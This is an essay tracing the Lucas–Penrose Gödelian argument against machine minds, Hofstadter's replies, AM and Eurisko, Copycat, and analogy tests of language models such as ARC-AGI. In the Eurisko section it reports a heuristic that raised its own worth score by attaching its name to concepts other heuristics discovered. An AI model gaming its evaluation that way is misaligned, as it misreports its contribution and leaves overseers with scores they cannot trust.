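The argument is still in circulation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to conscious computers, includes it among the reasons for thinking that no computer could be conscious. In the paper's version, no sufficiently expressive formal system can prove its own consistency, but insightful people can intuit the consistency of many such systems. That claim about people is reasonable but too weak, because a machine can also establish the consistency of many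 systems other than its own. A machine based on set theory, for example, can prove that arithmetic is consistent. Lucas needed people to be able to do this for every consistent system that might be a model of themselves. Even if they could, a further argument would be needed to connect mathematical ability to consciousness.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses related mathematics for a different purpose. It considers a system that never makes a false claim and that people trust never to make one. For any such system, there are problems that a person can solve, with a proof, but the system cannot. The person's proof relies on trusting that the system never errs, which means it cannot have given a certain answer, and this settles the problem. The paper's definition includes the knowledge that the machine is sound, which Lucas had to establish. The paper therefore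 does not claim to have shown a difference between human reasoning and AI.

The most direct recent challenge to Lucas disputes the supposed weakness of machines. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) accepts that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove the single formula Gödel used to express their consistency. It argues that this formula demands more than Hilbert meant by consistency, which was that no derivation ends in a contradiction. A computable procedure can take any derivation and supply a proof in arithmetic that it contains no contradiction, and arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. The paper concludes that no logical barrier prevents machines from checking their own reasoning, and that the Lucas–Penrose argument loses its basis.

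This weakens the common version of the argument, in which people can know that they are consistent and machines cannot. It does not affect the version that relies only on a machine's Gödel sentence, which remains unprovable in the machine's system. A sceptic may answer that an inconsistent system could also supply such proofs, since it can prove anything, and that they will reassure only someone who already trusts the system. But the same would be true of any proof that a system gave of its own consistency, including the one that Gödel showed to be impossible.

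## Why a program's rules are not rules of inference, 1961 to 2001

Lucas and his critics argued mostly about whether people can know that a machine is consistent. Hofstadter objected to an earlier step in Lucas's argument, which treats the rules a machine follows as rules for deriving statements from other statements. Lucas asked readers to write down the machine's situation before and after each operation, and then suggested "construing our rules as rules of inference", so that the record of what the machine did becomes a proof. This is reasonable for a machine built to derive theorems of arithmetic, which was the case Lucas described. Hofstadter replied that most programs are not like that machine, and that a program able to think would not be either.

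### Levels of description in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*

One can describe the same computer by its circuits, its program or the answers it gives, and a fact that is obvious in one description may be invisible in another. Hofstadter's 1979 book gives the example of a shared computer that runs well with up to about 35 users and then becomes very slow. A friend of his joked that somebody should find where the computer stores the number 35 and change it to 60. The number is not stored anywhere, because the limit results from the size of the memory, the speed of the equipment and the habits of the users.

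Hofstadter thought that beliefs and mistakes could arise in the same way. A person's neurons obey the laws of chemistry whether the person gets a sum right or wrong. He wrote under one of his drawings, "The brain is rational; the mind may not be." We can picture this as a large, false sum, "2 + 2 = 5", whose figures are made of tiny sums that are all correct.

The same could be true of a computer. Its circuits might add perfectly while the program they run forgets things, gets confused or stores false beliefs. Hofstadter even expected that a thinking computer might be slow and unreliable at arithmetic, because it would have no more use of its circuits' calculations than people have of their neurons'. He put this as a pun on Descartes: "I think, therefore I have no access to the level where I sum". (In Latin, *sum* means "I am".)

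This matters for Gödel's theorem because a formal system can describe the circuits completely, but its theorems are about stored numbers and how they change. If the machine has beliefs, they belong to a higher level, which may have no axioms or rules of inference.

Turing suggested in 1950 that machines, like a nuclear pile, might behave quite differently above a critical size. Lucas allowed that a very complex machine might start to have a mind of its own, but he said that it would then no longer count as a machine, because we must be able to understand the whole of a machine through the operations of its parts. Hofstadter's levels make this exception unnecessary. The limit of 35 users follows entirely from the parts, and an engineer with enough time could predict it from them, but it is not one of the rules that the computer follows.

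*Gödel, Escher, Bach* also answers Lucas's claim that a mind can always outdo a machine. Lucas had noted that a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences as axioms gives a system with its own Gödel sentence, so the process can start again. Mathematicians number the stages with ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers to ω, ω + 1, and eventually ω × 2 and ω². To write down the Gödel sentence for a stage, one needs a notation that specifies how to generate its axioms. Church and Stephen Kleene had shown in the 1930s that no mechanical scheme supplies a notation for every stage that can have one, so at irregular points one needs a new idea. Hofstadter concluded that every person will eventually meet a system too complicated for them to find its Gödel sentence. Lucas would have to show that people never run out of new ideas, and the history of mathematics is too short to show that.

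In the argument from levels, Hofstadter assumed that a computer could in principle simulate the physical processes in the brain. He stated this assumption as a version of the thesis that Turing's machines can compute anything computable. Penrose later denied that such a simulation is possible. Without the assumption, the argument still shows that a computer can make mistakes and hold false beliefs, but not that it can do everything a brain does.

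### The Boolean dream

Hofstadter's 1982 essay "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream" gave a name to the idea that thinking is a kind of deduction. George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854) had turned part of logic into algebra. If x stands for white things and y for sheep, then xy stands for white sheep. Picking out the white things twice is the same as doing it once, so xx = x. The only numbers that satisfy this equation are 0 and 1. The Boolean dream was that laws like these govern thought, so that a program with the right rules for handling statements would think.

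Hofstadter did not deny that computation produces thought. His essay is subtitled "Subcognition as Computation", and by subcognition he meant the many small events in the brain beneath any conscious thought. He thought these events follow rules but the thoughts they produce do not. He compared this to an ant colony. Each ant reacts to its neighbours in a few simple ways, and the colony finds food and moves its nest, although no ant has a plan for doing so.

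Hofstadter aimed the essay largely at Newell and Simon. Simon had remarked that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to recognise your mother, and Hofstadter replied that everything of interest happens below it. A program might store the word "mother" and apply rules to it, but he thought recognising her took most of the intelligence. He also asked what makes something a letter A. People recognise the letter in thousands of typefaces, including ones they have never seen, but nobody has written a definition that covers them all.

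Hofstadter concluded that artificial intelligence had to be "stood on its head" and work entirely from the bottom up, according to a New York Times article quoted in the online discussion *The man who would teach machines to think*. This claim is much stronger than he needed to answer Lucas, because a program that works from the top down can also reach false conclusions. A program using Minsky's frames, for instance, can assume that a bird can fly until it learns otherwise. Whether intelligence has to emerge from small events is a question for experiment, and Hofstadter's examples came mostly from perception, where programs based on logic were weakest.

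### The foreword of 2001

Hofstadter found Nagel and Newman's book in a shop in 1959, when he was fourteen, and it led him to the subject of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He edited the revised edition, which New York University Press published in 2001, and wrote its foreword. He praised almost all of the book but objected to its closing pages about computers.

Hofstadter complained that they treat a computer as if it could only produce theorems. A computer follows fixed rules for changing the numbers in its memory, but those rules don't require the numbers to stand for statements, or the statements to be true. People can program the machine to guess, look for resemblances or write nonsense, and its circuits work equally well in every case. He also thought that the comparison with the mind relied on a mistaken view of the mind, which he considered fundamentally "not a logic engine but an analogy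 engine" that also learns, guesses and corrects itself.

He found it ironic that this mistake appeared in a book about Gödel. To prove his theorem, Gödel had to show that numbers can encode things that are not numbers, such as formulas and proofs. Nagel and Newman explain this carefully, yet they then assume that a machine built to handle numbers can work only with truths about numbers. But a computer uses numbers as codes, just as Gödel did. In the standard code for text, the characters of "7 + 5 = 13" are the numbers 55, 32, 43, 32, 53, 32, 61, 32, 49 and 51. Nothing about these numbers is false, but a computer that copies them correctly also copies the false equation they encode.

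### A program that adds badly

A very small program is enough to test Hofstadter's claim. The simplest neural network has a single unit, which multiplies each input by a fixed number called a weight and adds the results to a constant. Suppose the weights are 1.1 and 1.0 and the constant is 0.2. Given whole numbers a and b, the unit computes 1.1a + 1.0b + 0.2, rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, and prints the result as a sum.

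| Inputs | Before rounding | The program prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 and 10 | 12.4 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| 10 and 2 | 13.2 | 10 + 2 = 13 |
| 7 and 5 | 12.9 | 7 + 5 = 13 |

The program is right whenever the first number is 0, 1 or 2. If the first number is between 3 and 12, the answer is one too high. No part of the computer has failed: 1.1 × 7 is exactly 7.7, the total is exactly 12.9, and 13 is the nearest whole number.

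We can describe this program in ordinary arithmetic. Counting in tenths removes the decimals, and adding five tenths and dropping the remainder is the same as rounding. So the program prints c for the inputs a and b exactly when 11a + 10b + 7 is at least 10c and less than 10c + 10. For 7 and 5 the total is 77 + 50 + 7 = 134, which lies between 130 and 140, so c is 13.

"Given 7 and 5, the program prints 13" is therefore a truth of arithmetic, and a formal system for arithmetic proves it in a few lines. The same system proves that 7 + 5 = 12 and disproves the statement the program prints, that 7 + 5 = 13, so it also proves that the program gives the wrong answer for 7 and 5.

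As with any program, there is also a formal system whose theorems are the strings the program prints. "7 + 5 = 13" is a theorem of that system, so the system is unsound if we read the strings in the usual way. But Gödel's theorem does not apply to it, because it contains only sums and has no rules of logic. If we gave it ordinary logic and the law that a + b = b + a, it would be inconsistent, since 2 + 10 = 12 and 10 + 2 = 13 would imply that 12 = 13.

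Lucas builds a formal system from a description of the machine's operations, and then says that its theorems are the conclusions the machine can "produce as being true". His argument needs both to hold for the same system. But the system that describes the one-unit network's operations does not have the network's conclusions as its theorems. The same problem arises with a program whose single instruction prints the Gödel sentence of the system that describes the machine. The system can prove that the program prints the sentence, but cannot prove the sentence itself.

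Nobody would credit this program with insight. Another one-line program could print the negation of the sentence. A defender of Lucas can fairly say that we should judge a machine by the output it would keep after checking its work, not by everything it prints.

### Lucas on machines that correct themselves

Lucas anticipated this move in 1961. He compared people's mistakes to occasional malfunctions in a machine that normally operates soundly. Once the machine has corrected its malfunctions, he thought, a consistent system remains, and that system has a Gödel sentence, so "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results".

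The bad adder follows its rules exactly and still goes wrong, so an error need not be a malfunction. Lucas did consider machines with errors built into their rules. He imagined an inconsistent machine with a "stop-rule" to hide its contradictions. When it proved both a statement and its negation, it might reject the one with the longer proof. Or it might rank its axioms and rules, and reject the lowest-ranked one used in the faulty proof.

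He found such machines irrational. They would accept an inference on one occasion and refuse it on another only because the result was unwelcome. He compared such a machine to a person who sees where an argument is leading and refuses to go on. He said that people also try out doubtful axioms and rules, but reject them altogether once they lead to a contradiction.

Mathematicians have sometimes relied on contradictory assumptions. To find the slope of the curve y = x², mathematicians in the early days of calculus increased x by a tiny amount h and divided the change in y by h, which gives 2x + h. They then dropped the h to get 2x. As the philosopher George Berkeley pointed out in 1734, this treats h as nonzero during the division and as zero afterwards. Mathematicians kept using the method for about another century, until they had a better foundation, and mostly avoided the arguments that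 would have led to nonsense. So a reasonable person can work for a long time in the way that Lucas called irrational, and even if it is irrational, a machine could still work that way.

The logician Hartley Rogers had made a better suggestion in 1957, that a machine could adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms. If one of them led to a contradiction, the machine would drop it and accept its negation. Lucas himself said that people do something close to this.

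Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the wrong statement, such as the negation of a Gödel sentence, which is false but leads to no contradiction. His main objection was that a machine must choose its axioms either at random or by definite rules. A machine that chose at random would not look intelligent, while Gödel's method would apply to one that followed definite rules, as it does to any other system, even if the axioms were only provisional.

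According to a footnote to that passage, Gödel's theorem applies if the additional axioms are "recursively enumerable", which means that a program can list them. A program can list every axiom that Rogers's machine ever adopts, but that list will include axioms the machine later drops. To list only the axioms the machine keeps, a program would have to determine which ones it will never drop, and in general no program can do this.

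### Procedures that may take back an answer

Logicians worked out the theory of such machines a few years later. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a procedure for answering yes-or-no questions may "change its mind" any finite number of times. Its last answer must be correct, but the procedure need not indicate that it is the last. E. Mark Gold independently published the same idea in the same journal issue and called it limiting recursion.

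A program that may change its answer can do more than one that must commit to its first. For example, no program can always answer correctly whether a machine will ever stop and then finish. A trial-and-error procedure can answer "no" at the start, run the machine, and change its answer to "yes" if the machine stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right, but someone who sees a "no" cannot tell whether it is final.

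A machine can run for a very long time before it stops. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, one machine runs for more than 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on, with fifteen tens in all, steps before stopping.

A procedure of this kind can do something that no formal system can. Suppose a program has a list of all the sentences of arithmetic, and works in rounds. Each round goes as follows:

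1. The program starts with the usual axioms of arithmetic. In round 100 it considers the first 100 sentences, in round 101 the first 101, and so on.
2. It takes the sentences in order. For each one, it searches for a contradiction between that sentence, the axioms and everything it has already accepted in this round. It spends more time on the search in each round than in the one before.
3. If it finds no contradiction, it accepts the sentence. If it finds one, it accepts the negation instead.

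The program starts by accepting the first sentence and switches to rejecting it only if it finds a contradiction, so this answer changes at most once. After that, the answer to the second sentence can change at most once more, and then likewise for the third. The answer to the tenth sentence can change at most 1,023 times in total. The program therefore settles on an answer to every sentence. If the usual axioms are consistent, its settled answers are consistent, because it rejects a sentence only when what it has already accepted implies the negation. They are also complete, since for each sentence it settles on either that sentence or its negation.

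No formal system with enough arithmetic can be both consistent and complete. The answers the program settles on are both, but this does not violate Gödel's theorem, because no program can list them. A program can list everything the first program accepts at one time or another, so that larger set corresponds to a formal system, but a highly inconsistent one.

Lucas believed that every Turing machine fails on Gödel's question. This program is a Turing machine, and a fixed table determines each of its steps, but its settled answers have no Gödel sentence of the kind he relied on.

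However, his worry about wrong choices was justified. Suppose the first sentence on the list is "the usual axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, consistent axioms cannot disprove this, so the program will never find a contradiction and will accept the false sentence in every round. Avoiding contradictions is not enough to reach the truth, and a better program would need other reasons for preferring one sentence to another.

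In 1975 the logician Robert Jeroslow extended the idea from single answers to whole systems of reasoning. In his "experimental logics", the axioms and rules of inference may change over time. At any given moment, a mechanical test can determine whether a string counts as a proof of a formula, but a proof that passes now may fail later. Jeroslow called a logic convergent if every formula that is provable at infinitely many moments has a proof that passes from some moment onwards. The sets of theorems of convergent logics are exactly the sets that Putnam's and Gold's procedures can decide. Experimental logics are a fairly good model of how mathematicians treated calculus and set theory, where they revised the axioms when something went wrong, but they leave out how mathematicians thought of the new axioms.

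### What no program can do

Even a program that may retract its answers cannot settle on exactly the truths of arithmetic. The proof uses the method that produced the Gödel sentence. Each round of such a program is a finite calculation, so arithmetic can express the statement "from some round onwards, the program always answers yes to sentence number n". We can construct a sentence L that is true if and only if the program does not settle on "yes" for L. L is false if the program settles on "yes" and true if it settles on "no", so the program is either wrong about L or never settles on an answer.

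To restart his contest with L in place of the Gödel sentence, Lucas would have to know whether L is true, and for that he would have to know which answer the program will settle on. Watching the program does not reveal this. A person may be able to work it out for a simple program, but if the program has made thousands of guesses, each of which affects the later ones, working it out may be as hard as any problem the program itself is working on.

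There can be no general signal that a procedure has settled. If there were, we could apply the trial-and-error procedure to the question of whether a machine stops, known as the halting problem, wait for the signal and read off the answer. But Turing's argument shows that no program can solve this problem. The halting problem therefore also limits programs that make mistakes, since any program that always gives a final answer will be wrong about some machine.

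The limit extends to nearly every question about programs. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs compute a function with a certain property and others do not, no program can always tell which do. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it adds correctly, though it is easy to show that the one-unit network does not.

These results concern programs that must be right about every case. They do not rule out a program that is right about almost every case anyone cares about, and they distinguish programs from people only if people can do better. They also hold for computers with any speed and amount of memory, so they do not explain why a particular program in 1958 or 2001 was less flexible than a child.

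### Playing well without a guarantee

In a 1990 reply to Penrose, Dennett used chess to show why the lack of a guaranteed method does not imply a limit on performance. He considered the argument that if a player is very good at achieving checkmate, and no practical algorithm is guaranteed to achieve it, then the player's skill cannot come from an algorithm. Both premises can be true of a chess computer, but the conclusion is false because the computer's skill does come from an algorithm.

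The computer runs an algorithm for playing legal chess, but not one for winning. Like Samuel's checkers program, it looks some moves ahead and relies on estimated scores, so its move is not guaranteed to be good. A complete analysis is infeasible because there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Deep Blue beat the world champion without one. It examined some 200 million positions a second, and at that rate would have needed nearly 10²⁹ years to look at every legal position once.

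Dennett thought that mathematicians might be in the same situation. Their brains might run an algorithm that is not an algorithm for finding mathematical truth but is still very good at finding it. Chess is finite, so a perfect method exists in principle and is only too slow, whereas no program can decide every statement of arithmetic, even with unlimited time. Penrose's inference still fails despite this difference, because if a program can play excellent chess without using a perfect method, a program may also do excellent mathematics even though no perfect method exists.

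Dennett's and Hofstadter's arguments each remove an objection to artificial intelligence, but they don't show how to write an intelligent program. The bad adder meets all the requirements of Hofstadter's reply, since it follows exact rules, can make mistakes, and isn't limited by a Gödel sentence, but it is useless. Anyone who knows how to add can quickly fix it by changing 1.1 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0. But nobody knew in 1979 or in 2001 what changes would turn a program that guesses badly into one that thinks flexibly.

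Hofstadter's own prediction about chess shows that the argument settles little about engineering. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might find chess boring and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue won its match eighteen years later and could only play chess.

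## Programs that explore concepts and make analogies, 1976 to 2026

A program that doesn't derive theorems still needs a way to choose its next step. Hao Wang's theorem generator of 1958 lacked a good test of whether a result was interesting. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a graduate student at Stanford, finished a program called AM that had many such tests but could not prove anything. It invented mathematical concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures that fitted the examples.

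### AM's path to the prime numbers

AM started with 115 concepts, most of them from elementary set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. Each concept was a record with about two dozen slots, including its definition, its examples and a numerical rating of its worth. Most of the slots were empty at first. The program used about 250 heuristics to fill them and to decide when to create a new concept. Lenat included no numbers or arithmetic among the starting concepts.

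The heuristics put tasks on an agenda, a list in order of priority, and gave reasons for each task. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* gives the example of looking for a generalization of the primes because they had turned out to be so useful. Additional reasons raised a task's priority, but by less and less. AM took the square root of the sum of the squares of the reasons' ratings, so two reasons rated 300 and 400 counted for 500 together. It always took the task at the top of the list, and it gave higher-priority tasks more computing time.

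AM reached the prime numbers roughly as follows:

1. It tested random pairs of objects for equality and found very few equal ones. One heuristic deals with a shortage of examples by loosening the definition. Under the looser definition, two lists counted as equal if they had the same length.
2. Another heuristic looks for a standard form that makes such objects identical. Replacing every item in a list with the letter T does this, since (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). These rows of T's work like the rows of hyphens in the pq-system, and Lenat named them numbers.
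3. AM applied its operations on lists to the rows. Joining two rows is addition, and replacing each T in one row with a copy of the other row is multiplication. The program arrived at multiplication in four different ways, which increased its worth.
4. It reversed multiplication, which gave the divisors of a number.
5. One heuristic recommends looking at the extreme cases of an interesting operation, in this case the numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 have two, and 4, 9, 25 and 49 have three.
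6. All the examples with three divisors were squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. This unexpected connection raised the worth of the numbers with two divisors, which are the primes.

AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. It also looked at the opposite extreme from primes, numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, 24 and 36. Lenat worked out a small theory of these numbers and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915. He also found a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry. Given angles of 0, 1 and every prime number of degrees up to 179, one can come within a degree of any angle up to 180 by adding two of them.

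According to Lenat, AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. However, AM only conjectured the theorems, which had held in the examples it tried. Most of its remaining inventions were already known or worthless. Its basic steps were also quite unlike rules of inference. A rule of inference should lead from truths to truths, but a heuristic that loosens a definition produces another definition, which can be more or less worth studying but is neither true nor false.

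### What AM's critics found

AM impressed many people, but it was hard to tell from Lenat's account how much the program had done. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They compared Lenat's general description with the detailed rules he had printed and found that the rules did not clearly explain some important steps, including the one that led to numbers. Lenat could also interrupt a run to name or recommend a concept, so part of the good judgment may have been his. Ritchie and Hanna used AM to illustrate a broader complaint, that researchers were building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what anyone could learn from them.

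Lenat admitted to some sloppiness and agreed that the field needed better standards of reporting, though he regretted that the critics had picked his program to make the point. He thought he could answer most of their detailed questions. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but "a methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out which parts mattered. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis praised Lenat's thesis as "startlingly original" but also listed "the cheats of AM" among the sins of the period.

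The most useful explanation came from Lenat himself. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace much of AM's success to the programming language Lisp, in which Lenat had written its definitions. The definition of equality for two lists is very short in Lisp. In English, it amounts to this:

- Two empty lists are equal.
- Two other lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other.

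If we delete "their first items are equal and", the definition still works, but it now tests whether two lists have the same length, which is the idea that leads to numbers. Lisp descends from mathematical work on functions, so short Lisp programs and slightly altered versions of them often define something a mathematician would recognise. AM could therefore find good concepts by making small changes almost blindly.

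This also explains why AM stalled. As it moved away from sets and lists, its definitions grew longer, and a random change to a long definition usually gives nonsense. The heuristics were also less useful in number theory, since Lenat had written them with sets in mind, and AM had no way to invent better ones. His next program, which he describes in *EURISKO*, treated heuristics as concepts it could study and change. At first this did not work, because a heuristic in Lisp was a long piece of code and small changes nearly always ruined it. Lenat had to design a new language in which a heuristic consisted of many small parts.

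Eurisko then had some success, including fleet designs that won Lenat a national war-game tournament in 1981. It also showed how a score for interest can go wrong. One new heuristic quickly rose almost to the highest possible worth. Lenat's group found that it waited for other heuristics to produce a valuable concept and then added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Hofstadter's 2001 foreword used AM as an example of a computer doing something other than deriving theorems. It is a good example despite the criticisms of AM, because even if Lenat had guided every run, the machine would still have been computing definitions, scores and guesses. But AM is weak evidence that a program can explore mathematics as flexibly as a person. It had one very good run of discoveries, in a notation that happened to suit them, and few researchers managed to build on the program.

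### Copycat

Hofstadter's group worked on a much smaller problem. Melanie Mitchell joined his laboratory at the University of Michigan in the 1980s, and according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), the two worked closely for six years on Copycat, a program that solves puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Almost everyone answers ijl. One could also answer ijd, by replacing the last letter with d, or ijk, by replacing every c with d. No rule of logic makes these answers wrong, but they seem like worse ways of doing the same thing.

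*The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) describes Copycat's three main parts in detail. The first, the Slipnet, is a network of about 60 concepts, including the letters, "leftmost", "successor", "group" and "opposite". Each concept's activation rises when the program finds an instance of it and then fades. Links join related concepts, and a short link makes it easy to substitute one concept for the other, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call a slippage. The lengths change during a run. For example, the links between "left" and "right" and between "successor" and "predecessor" are both labelled "opposite", so both get shorter when "opposite" becomes active.

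Each concept also has a fixed depth. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts stay active longer and resist slippage, because a good analogy usually keeps what is essential and lets the details change.

The second part, the Workspace, holds the three strings and the structures the program has found in them so far. A structure may be a bond between neighbouring letters, a group of bonded letters, or a bridge between things that play the same role in two strings. Small pieces of code called codelets build and destroy these structures. One codelet may detect that two neighbouring letters are the same, a second may estimate whether a bond between them would fit the other structures, and a third may build it.

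The third part, the Coderack, holds the codelets that have yet to run, each with a number for its urgency. The program picks the next one at random, favoring the more urgent ones. If it always picked the most urgent, it would never explore a possibility that seemed unpromising at first. Hofstadter and Mitchell call the result a parallel terraced scan. Copycat examines many possibilities superficially and only a few in depth, and it keeps changing which ones it examines in depth.

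The temperature, a number from 0 to 100, controls how random Copycat's choices are. It is high when the program has found little structure and falls as the structures become stronger and fit together better. If one option has twice the weight of another, Copycat is twice as likely to choose it at a medium temperature, much more than twice as likely at a low temperature, and only slightly more likely at a high one. One way to get this effect is to raise the weights to a power that increases as the temperature falls. A power of 1/2 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1, a power of 1 gives 2 to 1, and a power of 4 gives 16 to 1.

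### What does xyz become?

The puzzle becomes harder with xyz, because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but Copycat's alphabet does not go round in a circle. Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, follow one run on this problem:

1. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets build bonds between neighbouring letters and a bridge from the c in abc to the z in xyz, because both are rightmost. The temperature falls to 76 and then to 71.
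2. Codelets group abc as letters that go up the alphabet from left to right. The program describes the change to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
3. They group xyz in the same way and connect it to abc letter by letter. Everything fits, and the temperature drops almost to zero.
4. The program tries to apply the rule to xyz and fails, because z has no successor. The temperature jumps to 100, and codelets start to break up the existing structures.
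5. The failure strongly activates the concept of the letter z. Activation spreads from there to "last in the alphabet" and on to "first in the alphabet".
6. A codelet can now propose a bridge from the a in abc to the z in xyz. It requires two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last".
7. Once this bridge is in place, codelets regroup xyz as letters that go down the alphabet from right to left. The temperature falls to 60 and keeps falling.
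8. The slippages turn the rule into "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the program prints wyz.

The answer is elegant because abc starts at one end of the alphabet and xyz, read backward, starts at the other. However, the program rarely found it. On most runs codelets either never built the bridge from a to z or soon destroyed it. The program more often answered xyd (replacing the last letter with d), xyz (replacing every c with d) or yyz (replacing the leftmost letter with its successor).

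Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, ran Copycat about 650 times on another problem: if abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become? It gave nine different answers. Five are listed below, from most to least frequent.

| Answer | How it copies the change from abc to abd | Average final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | The last group moves to the next letter | 42 |
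| mrrjjk | The last single letter moves to the next letter | 52 |
| mrrjjjj | The last group becomes one letter longer | 14 |
| mrrjkk | The last two letters move to the next letter | 49 |
| mrrjjj | Every c becomes d, so nothing changes | 65 |

Most people also answer mrrkkk. The answer mrrjjjj depends on noticing that the groups in mrrjjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3, which go up as a, b and c do, so 1-2-3 should become 1-2-4. Its low final temperature means that it rests on stronger and more coherent structures than the other answers, but the program reached it much less often than mrrkkk. Similarly, a person may well prefer an answer that they would not have thought of.

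Like the program that adds badly, Copycat still has an exact formal description, because a fixed procedure generates its random choices from a number called a seed. One could prove in a formal system that a certain seed leads to wyz, but not that wyz is the right answer.

Marshall (1999), in *Metacat*, points out that Copycat finds patterns in the letters but not in its own processing, so it cannot explain why one analogy is better than another and can reach the same dead end repeatedly. Marshall, also a student of Hofstadter's, wrote an extended version that records what it has tried, detects when it is repeating itself and compares its answers.

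### The dispute over high-level perception

Copycat receives bare letters and has to work out how to group them. In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter argued that most programs skip this step. They used the term high-level perception for turning raw information into a description in terms of concepts, and claimed that it cannot be separated from reasoning, because the right description depends on what one is thinking about. If somebody compares DNA to a zipper, it matters that it has two strands that separate. If they compare it to the source code of a program, only the sequence of its units matters. A program that starts from one fixed description of DNA will miss one of the two analogies, unless somebody gives it a different description for each.

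Their main target was the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner had developed in the 1980s. SME takes two descriptions written in a logical notation and looks for the best match between them. In one of its standard examples, the first description concerns a beaker and a vial that are joined by a pipe:

- The pressure in the beaker is greater than the pressure in the vial.
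- This causes water to flow from the beaker to the vial.
- The diameter of the beaker is greater than the diameter of the vial.

The second concerns hot coffee and an ice cube with a metal bar between them. The temperature of the coffee is greater than that of the ice cube, and heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube.

SME first pairs up statements that express the same relation. "Greater than" occurs twice in the first description, so the difference in temperature could correspond to either the difference in pressure or the difference in diameter. SME then combines pairs into larger matches, allowing each thing only one partner, and gives a higher score to matches that belong to a connected system. It chooses pressure because "causes" connects the difference in pressure to the flow of water, whereas nothing depends on the diameter. Finally, SME copies over what is missing from the second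 description and proposes that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. This is true, but it does not follow from the descriptions, and an equally good match could suggest something false.

Chalmers and colleagues objected that whoever writes such descriptions has already done the hard part. The people who described coffee and beakers had picked a few facts out of many and expressed them in matching terms. The same could be said of AM, whose success owed much to a well-chosen notation.

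Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues replied in 1998. They agreed that building descriptions is important but saw no reason why it had to be the same process as matching them. Two separate processes can take turns, so that a poor match leads to a new description and a new attempt. They pointed out that SME had worked on descriptions generated by other programs for purposes unrelated to demonstrating SME. SME could also deal with physics, stories and diagrams, while Copycat could deal only with letters.

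The last point is strong because people had also prepared Copycat's concepts by hand. Hofstadter and Mitchell write that they gave certain concepts great depth because they had seen them "crop up over and over again". The link from "first" to "last" that makes wyz possible was there before the run began. Copycat chooses its own description of each problem, but from a very small stock. The critics were right that SME's examples left out a large part of making an analogy, but they did not rule out a separate matching process as part of a complete system. Neither side had a program that could find the right concepts for an ordinary situation.

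### Letter strings and coloured grids

Language models, large neural networks trained to predict text, changed the dispute because nobody gives them a Slipnet or a description in logic. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string problems modelled on Copycat's. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most kinds.

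GPT-3's training text contained the alphabet countless times and might have contained Copycat's puzzles as well, which raised doubts about its results. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested this by changing the alphabet. Suppose that b and u trade places, so that the order begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. If auc changes to aud, then stb should change to stv, but somebody who falls back on the usual alphabet will replace b with c and answer stc. People did nearly as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the scores of GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 fell sharply.

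Webb and colleagues answered that the altered puzzles also test the ability to find one's place in an unfamiliar list, and that these models were bad at counting positions. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs for the counting, it did about as well as people. The failures therefore showed that GPT-4's skill depended on familiar material more than people's did, but not that it was unable to see the analogy.

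Those models are now several generations old, but a better-known test of the same ability is still used on newer ones. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published this test, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that the largest shape takes on the colour of the smallest. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old solutions is of limited use.

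GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing. The organisers released a harder version in March 2025, and the models of the time scored only a few per cent on it. By February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 had reached 84.6% on the harder version, compared with about 60% for the average person in the organisers' own tests. It is therefore no longer plausible that computers cannot find a new rule from a few examples. But experimenters usually give language models the grids as rows of numbers, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model can see the shapes in a picture.

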